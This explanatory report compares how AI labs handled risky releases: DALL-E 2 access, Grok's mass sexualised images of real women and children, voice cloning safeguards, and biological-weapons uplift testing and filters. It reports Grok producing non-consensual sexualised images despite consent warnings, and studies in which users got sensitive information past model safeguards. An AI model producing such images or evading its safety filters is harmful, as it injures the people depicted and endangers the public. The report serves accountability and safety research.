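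OpenAI also had far more evidence. More than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2 and making over 2 million images a day, so the company learned about as much in two days as it had in the first six weeks. A small trial with selected users can miss rare abuses that appear at that scale, which is a good reason to expand access in stages and then lift the limits if the results are reassuring.

The most visible change was in the competition. By late September anyone could use Midjourney, and anyone with a suitable computer could run Stable Diffusion without a filter, so OpenAI's waitlist no longer stopped people from making realistic fake pictures. OpenAI could have soundly argued in public that admitting everyone now added less risk. Instead, it attributed its decision to its own progress, an explanation that is more flattering and harder to check.

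OpenAI's later release can be explained without a rival. The company had widened access at every step since April, and its largest jump, the million invitations, came 33 days before Stable Diffusion's public launch. Because it had just started selling image credits, it would have wanted to end the waitlist sooner or later. But it had set no test in advance for doing so, so nothing in its published plans required it to open in September rather than December. People were clearly waiting for access, since the number of users had passed 3 million by the time of OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), 36 days after the waitlist ended. Competition probably hastened a decision that OpenAI was already approaching, though the public record cannot show by how much.

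OpenAI also gave up only part of its restraint, dropping the waitlist for DALL-E 2 but keeping the content filters. If it had simply matched its least careful competitor, it would have loosened the filters too, since Stable Diffusion's users could avoid theirs. The waitlist was by then putting OpenAI at a disadvantage and protecting few people, but the filters still kept OpenAI's own service from producing abusive images, whatever other companies did.

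### Grok and sexual images of real people

Sexual images of people who never agreed to them are the clearest harm from this technology. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, according to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) compares that count with a much faster surge that began on X in late December 2025. Those images came from Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, which owned X, rather than from an open model.

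Grok had a public account on X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for verified adult subscribers in August 2025. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Many users had asked it to undress women and children.

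Two investigations estimated how many of the pictures were sexual:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | Classification of the sample, then a statistical estimate for the total |
| Share judged sexual | At least 41% | About 65% |
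| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million, of women | Just over 3 million, of women, men and children |
| Children | No separate estimate | More than 23,000 |

The Center, which researches online hate, counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its total includes pictures much milder than those on a deepfake forum. Its figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone would allow a true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. It is also an estimate of sexualised pictures and not a finding that each was illegal. But even the low end is a very large number for eleven days, and the newspaper's separate analysis supports the overall scale. (Musk sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.)

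X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users on 8 January, and output fell sharply. The following week it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. These steps were possible because Grok was hosted, and Stability AI could not have done the same with copies of Stable Diffusion. But xAI used this control only in part, since Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private.

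Nine Reuters journalists then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 prompts, a drop that could be due to chance. When Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused.

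This comparison is cleaner than most between labs because the testers used matching requests. A lack of known safeguards can't explain the result either, since OpenAI was already rejecting uploads of realistic faces in July 2022. Later tests by the magazine WIRED had slightly more mixed results. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked prompts for degrading images of celebrities, but Gemini refused one and fulfilled another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

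Other evidence suggests that safety was a low priority at xAI. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting on internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports covered Grok, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the company removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

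X had a commercial incentive to leave the feature on. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, though he did not mention the images. xAI answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies", while X claimed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. The gap between X's claim and the test results is stronger evidence about safety culture than a waitlist is, because by mid-January the company knew of the harm and could have switched the feature off everywhere.

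OpenAI, Meta and Google kept their refusals in place that month despite Grok's surge in attention, perhaps because copying Grok was likely to bring lawsuits and disgrace as well as traffic. Their restraint is therefore better evidence of how little they stood to gain than of their values.

### The response of regulators

Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks after X announced its restrictions. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images without consent, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent them. The European Commission announced an investigation of X on 26 January.

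Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had opened its own inquiry on 12 January, under a law that allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law covers platforms on which users share material, but Ofcom explained in February that it had limited power over standalone chatbots, as Figueiredo (2026) reported. The looser rules remained on Grok's app and website. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British privacy law, opened a separate inquiry into both X and xAI.

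Neither of the main European investigations had led to a penalty over Grok by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, narrowed the British case to illegal content and reported no findings on it. Vergnolle described the Commission's case as still open on 3 December and warned that regulators faced heavy American pressure to relax enforcement.

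The EU had meanwhile written a more direct rule. From 2 December its AI Act prohibited AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, along with child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Before offering a system in the EU, providers must now build in adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). A lab that blocks such requests there is now obeying the law, so its refusals will reveal less about its culture than they did in January. Compliance was slow elsewhere in the market, and a day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

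## Voice cloning, 2023 to 2026: one lab withholds a product its rivals sell

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a program that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but declined to offer it to the public. The start-up ElevenLabs had been offering much the same ability for 14 months. OpenAI had built Voice Engine in late 2022, so the two companies had the technology at about the same time. More than two and a half years after the announcement, OpenAI still let only approved customers copy a voice from a recording.

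### Why a short recording is enough

Voice cloning is a form of text-to-speech. The user supplies some text and a recording of someone speaking, and the program reads the text aloud in that person's voice. Older systems needed hours of recordings, because developers trained a separate model for each speaker.

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a single model trained on recordings of speech paired with transcripts. The model learned which sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text, across many voices, accents and styles. Because it can already generate speech, it uses a sample of a new voice only for how that speaker sounds, so it can copy the voice from a few sentences without further training. Like DALL-E 2, it is a diffusion model, and it refines random noise until the result resembles the way the person in the sample would say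 the words.

Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample of her voice from a video she had made for a school project. Many people have posted that much speech online, so an impostor can usually find a sample of theirs too.

### OpenAI's preview

OpenAI began testing Voice Engine privately with a small group of partners in late 2023. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) named five, including Lifespan, HeyGen and an education company. HeyGen used the model to translate videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. The partners had to get explicit consent from anyone whose voice they copied and tell listeners that the speech was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also monitored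 how the partners used the model and added a hidden watermark that lets it trace recordings back to Voice Engine.

The company said it was holding back because of the potential for misuse, which it called especially worrying in an election year. It said any broad release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. These conditions were more specific than any OpenAI had set for GPT-2 or DALL-E 2, and outsiders could later verify whether it had met them.

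Voice Engine had already been powering ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023, and that November OpenAI had started selling developers access to six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. OpenAI was therefore withholding only the ability to choose whose voice the model copied. It could restrict that ability while selling the preset voices because it hosted the model and controlled its inputs.

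In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different actress.

OpenAI had also come closer to a launch than its announcement suggested. BGR, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model to developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, and had already set prices. It then postponed the launch and announced the preview three weeks later without opening sign-ups. The Associated Press (2024) reported that OpenAI had filed a related trademark application on 19 March, ten days before the announcement, so the company evidently expected to sell voice products in some form. But the original plan covered only 100 developers, chosen for the social benefit or responsibility of their projects, so OpenAI replaced one restricted release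 with a smaller one.

### ElevenLabs and its first week

ElevenLabs opened its test version to the public on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. Its Voice Lab feature let users clone a voice from a small sample. Six days later, users of the forum 4chan were posting clips in which imitations of Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and others made racist remarks, Vice reported.

The company responded on Twitter on 30 January, saying most people were using the tool well but it had seen a growing number of misuse cases. It asked the public for ideas. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* listed the options the company was considering. The company could require payment details or identity documents, ask users to record a prompted text to prove they had the right to a voice, or drop Voice Lab and review every request by hand.

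Within two days ElevenLabs had chosen milder measures. It would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content and launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023). Requiring payment made users easier to trace and deterred some pranksters, but it did not show whether the person whose voice was cloned had agreed to it.

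ElevenLabs deserves credit for responding quickly, but the abuse was easy to foresee because people had already used image generators to make fake pornography of celebrities. ElevenLabs learned about the problem by exposing the public to it, while OpenAI tried to learn about it from a few partners under contract. ElevenLabs got information faster, but its approach harmed the people whose voices were copied.

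### Research models and open weights

Like OpenAI, Meta held back a voice-cloning model, Voicebox, which it announced in June 2023. The model was trained to fill in missing stretches of speech from the surrounding audio, and it could match a voice from a two-second sample. Meta published a paper but neither the model nor its code, citing the risk of misuse. This was unusual for Meta, which was then the leading advocate of open weights among large companies and published its Llama 2 language model the following month.

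Microsoft did much the same with VALL-E 2 in June 2024. VALL-E 2 turns speech into a sequence of codes and predicts the next code, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word. Its developers reported that it matched human speech on two standard collections of recordings. They described it as purely a research project and said Microsoft had no plans to put it in a product or widen access.

Meanwhile, smaller developers published capable cloning models for anyone to download. OpenVoice, from the start-up MyShell and academic partners, appeared at the start of 2024, and F5-TTS followed that October. In May 2025 Resemble AI, which also sells cloning as a service, published Chatterbox. Chatterbox watermarks its output, but people who run the code themselves can remove the watermarking step.

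In August 2025, Microsoft also released VibeVoice, an open speech model that could imitate a voice from a sample. It disabled the project's code page the next month, saying people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent, but others had already copied the model. Microsoft had withheld one voice cloner and released another within about 14 months, which makes it hard to attribute either choice to a settled company culture. The decisions may instead have depended on which research team was involved, or on how common such models had become.

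### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products that anyone could use online. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice with each product, using existing audio (IT Brew, 2025). An impostor would do the same with a clip from social media. NBC Miami reported the result and price for each product.

| Product | What the company required | How well it worked | Price |
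|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticking a box to confirm the right to use the voice | No technical barrier | $5 |
| Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | The same, or a similar statement | No technical barrier | Free |
| Resemble AI | Recording the voice live | Testers played the clip from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | Recording a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective | Free |

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC counted five products with easily bypassed safeguards because it included Resemble AI. Descript's statement was hard to fake without a clone from another service, but three of the other services would make one for free.

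The test measured how easily someone could get past each company's checks, not how often criminals did so. It also left out measures that work after a clone exists, such as tracing recordings and closing accounts. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* noted that some companies did not answer the researchers' questions. Even with these limits, the test showed that ElevenLabs still relied on a tick box two years after it had considered asking users to record a prompted text, which is roughly what Descript did. ElevenLabs had had time to add that check.

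ElevenLabs had made more progress on public figures. In early 2024 it began blocking clones of leading American and British politicians under a policy called "no-go voices". By the time of the test, the system covered hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. Such a list doesn't protect private individuals, such as a grandson whose voice a fraudster copies to ask his grandmother for money.

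Bad publicity apparently did not fix the weakest products. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, asked federal and state authorities to investigate Speechify, alleging that it still relied on little more than a tick box. The allegation comes from an opponent of the company, but it matches what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier.

### Evidence of harm

The best-known misuse came two months before OpenAI's announcement. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged it. Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, wrote that this took only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended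 the account of the person who made the recording, after the security company Pindrop traced the audio to its technology.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, had settled for $1 million the month before. The FCC acted against Kramer under a caller identification law because the calls had falsely displayed someone else's number (Inside Global Tech, 2024). The number belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party (Fortune, 2024). In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

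The FCC penalised the caller and the telephone company, not the company whose software produced the voice. According to Telecompetitor, it also ruled that robocalls with cloned voices are illegal without the consent of the person called. That rule applies to callers too, so a cloning company with weak checks gained customers while facing little of the legal risk.

Fraud is probably the more common harm, but it is harder to measure. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the bureau's internet crime centre that year. Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, in which criminals used AI for written conversations and fake celebrity videos as well as voices. Another $30 million came from scams in which someone impersonates a company's executive or supplier to obtain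 a payment.

The scams most closely tied to voice cloning are "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency. Victims reported losing much less to these, just over $5 million. That figure is almost certainly too low because, as PPC Land pointed out, the FBI applied its AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI. A grandmother who believes she spoke to her grandson has no reason to mention it, and many victims never complain.

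The Consumer Federation of America's complaint about Speechify cited a much larger figure. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency. But that total covers every kind of imposter, including those who send text messages or fake bank alerts, and the agency did not attribute any share of it to AI. The official figures show that cloned voices cause losses of at least a few million dollars a year, but the upper limit is unknown. They are too coarse to show whether any one company's safeguards reduced those losses.

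### What OpenAI sells in 2026

OpenAI eventually brought voice cloning to market as Custom Voices, the name it had planned in 2024. In December 2025, it announced "broader access" to the product and promoted it to businesses that wanted a distinctive voice for their brand (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). OpenAI still limited it to "eligible customers", who had to apply through its sales staff. The same restrictions applied in September 2026, when OpenAI launched a new voice model for developers (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

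In late October 2026, OpenAI's guide for developers required two recordings for each cloned voice. In one, the speaker had to read a fixed sentence consenting to the copy, and the request failed if they departed from the script at all. The other was the sample to be cloned, which had to come from the same person. An approved organisation could create at most 20 voices this way.

OpenAI has therefore largely met the first of its 2024 conditions, at least for its approved customers. The second condition was a list of forbidden voices. The guide doesn't describe one, although it tells customers not to impersonate anyone. OpenAI may have a list it doesn't describe, or may think that vetting customers makes one unnecessary. ElevenLabs, by contrast, was blocking famous voices by early 2025 but asked ordinary users only to tick a box about consent.

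OpenAI's consent recording has the same weakness as Descript's. In principle, an impostor could clone a voice on a service with weak checks, use the clone to read OpenAI's consent sentence, and submit both recordings. Vetting by sales staff makes this much less likely, because the impostor would first have to pass as a legitimate business.

OpenAI applies looser rules to voices that don't copy a real person. Any developer can describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent, and OpenAI's software will create it. An organisation can make up to 100 of these voices. This fits OpenAI's stated reason for restraint, because the company has kept control over custom voices made from recordings, which could be stolen.

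### Commercial position and its limits as an explanation

Voices were ElevenLabs' whole business, while OpenAI earned most of its money from ChatGPT and its language models. A long delay might have ruined ElevenLabs, but it was a minor loss for OpenAI. OpenAI's restraint is therefore weak evidence of a safety culture, as is its delay of GPT-2. Meta and Microsoft, which also held back, had even less need to sell cloned voices.

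OpenAI also had reasons for caution that would have applied to a lab indifferent to safety. It was far better known than ElevenLabs, so a politician's voice faked with its software would have drawn more attention from the press and regulators. The planned launch date fell six weeks after the Biden call, in a year of national elections. OpenAI also cited its voluntary commitments, which gave the American government some informal influence over the decision.

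But commercial need does not explain the whole pattern. ElevenLabs could have kept selling preset voices while it built a consent check, as OpenAI did, so it did not need to offer unrestricted cloning to survive. Resemble AI relied on synthetic voices as heavily as ElevenLabs did, yet it tried to make users record live. Speechify is best known for an app that reads documents aloud, and cloning was an extra, yet it only asked users to tick a box. Among the six products that Consumer Reports tested, a company's dependence on cloning did not reliably predict how strong its safeguards were. Some of the difference must come from what each company's managers thought they owed to people who were not their customers.

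That comparison is more informative about culture than OpenAI's decision is. A small firm that adds a consent check can still sell its product, but it loses some sign-ups and gives up money it could use. OpenAI gave up less, because selling through account managers to vetted businesses is also an ordinary way to sell an expensive product, and companies that want a branded voice are probably better customers than individuals who want to clone a friend's voice. OpenAI has kept this restriction far longer than it kept the DALL-E 2 waitlist, perhaps because the restriction was both cautious and good for business.

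### Whether withholding the model prevented harm

OpenAI's decision probably prevented little fraud, because a fraudster it refused could go elsewhere within minutes. By March 2024 anyone could clone a voice cheaply on a commercial website or at home with downloaded software. A year after OpenAI's announcement, Consumer Reports could still clone its employee's voice with at least five products.

OpenAI's decision to withhold its voice-cloning product may have prevented some misuse. Many people who misuse a tool do so casually and would not look for another if the one they already had blocked them. ChatGPT had far more users than any voice start-up, so a cloning feature there would have made cloning available to people who had never heard of ElevenLabs. The decision also kept OpenAI from competing on price in a market where several firms were already giving clones away. Nobody has measured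 either effect.

OpenAI also hoped that its preview would push others to prepare. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Recorded Future, a security company, had reported in 2023 that cloned voices could defeat such checks and that criminals were abusing the technology. In July 2025, 16 months after the preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers.

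## Help with biological weapons, 2025 to 2026: similar findings, unequal precautions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against people using it to make biological weapons. The company had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule that out. By the end of August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also reported strong biological abilities in their newest models and described extra safeguards.

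All four companies offered these models to ordinary customers, so none was limited to a waitlist like DALL-E 2 or withheld like Voice Engine. The companies differed in when they acted, how well they could show that their safeguards worked, and how much they told the public. Other developers, and eventually OpenAI too, published the weights of some models. This created a sharper split, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its protections.

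### How labs measure uplift

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, beyond what their existing tools allow. Nobody can measure it directly for biological weapons, because that would mean asking people to make them. Labs use substitute tests, ranging from exam questions to weeks of harmless laboratory work.

Exam questions are the cheapest kind of test. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. In its hardest version, which requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones, expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The leading model when the test was published in 2025 outperformed 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialisms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, notes that 172 of the questions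 require images and that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge that could be useful for misuse, but not the ability to carry it out.

Such tests soon stopped distinguishing between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with its ordinary protections, already scored higher than the virologists. OpenAI used a related set of 350 questions, and even its older GPT-4o scored above the human average of 40%. A model that can't answer these questions probably can't help much with a weapon, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model can, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

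Labs therefore talk about whether they can rule a capability out. A developer can say that a model lacks the dangerous ability while it fails the tests, but once it passes, the developer needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as controlled trials or long sessions with weapons experts. Anthropic later explained that, because of better test results, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training. A lab in that position can add protections at once or hold the model back until the evidence arrives, which may take months. The results of the largest laboratory trial of mid-2025 models appeared nine months after Opus 4 went on sale.

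### What the trials found

Three trials compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Anthropic ran one before releasing its Claude 4 models. Researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests models, ran a second on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The third took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research organisation Active Site, reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

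| | Anthropic | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 8 to 10 per group | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to two days | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Work | Writing a plan to obtain a biological weapon | Answering biology questions and writing code | Laboratory steps for producing a harmless virus |
| Main result | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% without | 4.16 times more accurate with models | 5.2% finished the main sequence with models, 6.6% without |

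Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its trial, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the point of significant extra risk at 5 times, so Opus 4 was within the acceptable limit. But the groups were very small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the limit. Every participant also made critical errors, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

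Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models beat experts working without them on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. All the written and multiple-choice results come from only ten people, none with a scientific background. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests the novices did not know how to get the best answers or recognise them.

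In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This reflects badly on the labs' ordinary refusals, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's new protections, because Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it.

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments, so participants had to work out the steps and which materials to request. Half of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Of the 77 participants with models, 4 completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

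The models may still have helped. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

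The trial was also less conclusive than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the other group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together the major AI developers, provided part of the funding. It had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication but no authority over the design.

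The two 2026 studies disagree partly because Zhang and colleagues scored answers, while Hong and colleagues scored what people produced in the laboratory. In the laboratory study, participants with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video shows technique better than text does. Models also recommended wrong materials for one of the tasks, an error a novice is unlikely to notice. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

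Neither result settles whether the labs' precautions were necessary. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest advantage, but it supplied the equipment and materials a real attacker would have to obtain. It also tested people with little laboratory experience, whereas the experts who tried ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI thought graduate students would benefit most. Models have improved greatly since then, and people have had more practice using them.

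### Four decisions by closed labs

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (2025) | May | 17 July | 1 August | 9 July |
| Safety report | At launch | At launch | At launch | 20 August |
| Lab's conclusion | Could not rule out the threshold | High, as a precaution | Could not rule out the threshold | Low overall risk, with filters |
| Fewer limits for vetted users | Yes | Planned | None described | None described |

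Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was mixed. It scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 72% on another, which was in the uncertain range. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous Claude model and far short of the 27 that would have caused alarm. Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model it released at the same time.

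Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to protect its next most advanced model before knowing whether it would need to. It wanted to have the protections ready and start improving them early. OpenAI had also defended its staged release of GPT-2 as practice, but Anthropic was practising on a model that might actually have been dangerous.

Its main protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information related to biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on invented examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. It also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Vetted organisations could receive exemptions from particular filters.

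Anthropic also promised to protect the model's weights against theft. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the promise had a large exception for insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic added this exception shortly before it had to meet the security standard, presumably because it could not meet the standard otherwise. It relaxed its security rules even though it did more than its rules required on filters.

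Two months later, OpenAI placed a product in its High category for biological risk for the first time, Fortune (2025) reported. The product, ChatGPT Agent, could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it. OpenAI was now considering the total change, whereas it had justified the final release of GPT-2 by comparing the model with the version just before it.

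SecureBio's testers gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They saw substantial benefits for people with laboratory experience, but also errors that could set such people back by months.

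OpenAI ran all the agent's conversations through two filters. A fast classifier detected anything related to biology, and a slower model checked whether it was dangerous. In tests, the first filter caught 96% of biological content. The second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a set of deliberately difficult examples, but about a third of what it flagged there was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more of the dangerous material. It also banned offending accounts and was building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

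According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, this was the first time OpenAI had argued that a system was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the precautionary rating. OpenAI gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next flagship model.

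Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer on hard problems. Eight internal and seven external experts played out attack scenarios and judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the model had reached an early-warning level and that further study would show whether it had crossed the full threshold. After an internal council reviewed the safety argument, the company launched the model in the Gemini app with limits on use, monitoring, and interventions to block dangerous answers. But Google did not publish how often these protections failed, so outsiders could not compare them with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

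xAI launched Grok 4 without any safety report, as Nolan (2025) described in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company had promised to be open about its models' abilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He worked for a competitor, but one that had published its own results at launch.

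xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared 42 days after the model's launch on 9 July. Grok 4 had scored 60% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test through xAI's API and 71% through its website. The virologists' 22.1% came from the full test, so the comparison is rough. The model card describes biology as the area of highest concern but rates the overall risk of misuse as low. It reports that xAI had put narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products, but not how well they worked or when xAI added them, so outsiders can't tell whether they were running at launch.

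AI Lab Watch called xAI's claims dubious, partly because Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, but acknowledged that the filters might be narrow but effective. Microsoft, which sold access to Grok 4 on its cloud platform, also found it more likely to produce harmful content than the other models it had evaluated on the platform (Microsoft's *Grok 4* page). By November, xAI was reporting error rates for its biology filter (*Grok 4.1 Model Card*, 2025). This brought its disclosure closer to its competitors', but only after xAI had spent six weeks selling Grok 4, which outscored virologists, without explaining its protections. xAI's slow response to the sexual images that Grok made the following winter fits this pattern.

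### Chinese models and gpt-oss

On 11 July 2025, two days after the Grok 4 launch, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Willison (2025) counted it among at least eight models Chinese labs released that month and wrote that the best open-weight models now undeniably came from China.

OpenAI had planned to publish its own open-weight model the following week, after already postponing it once. Within a day of Kimi K2's release, Sam Altman postponed the launch indefinitely to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning the company could not withdraw the model later.

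OpenAI lost attention by delaying while its competitors were publishing quickly, so the delay is some evidence of caution. It may also have had a commercial purpose. Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* presented it as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese developers. OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its model after seeing a strong competitor, though nothing public shows whether it did. But the work it published afterwards supports its stated reason for the delay.

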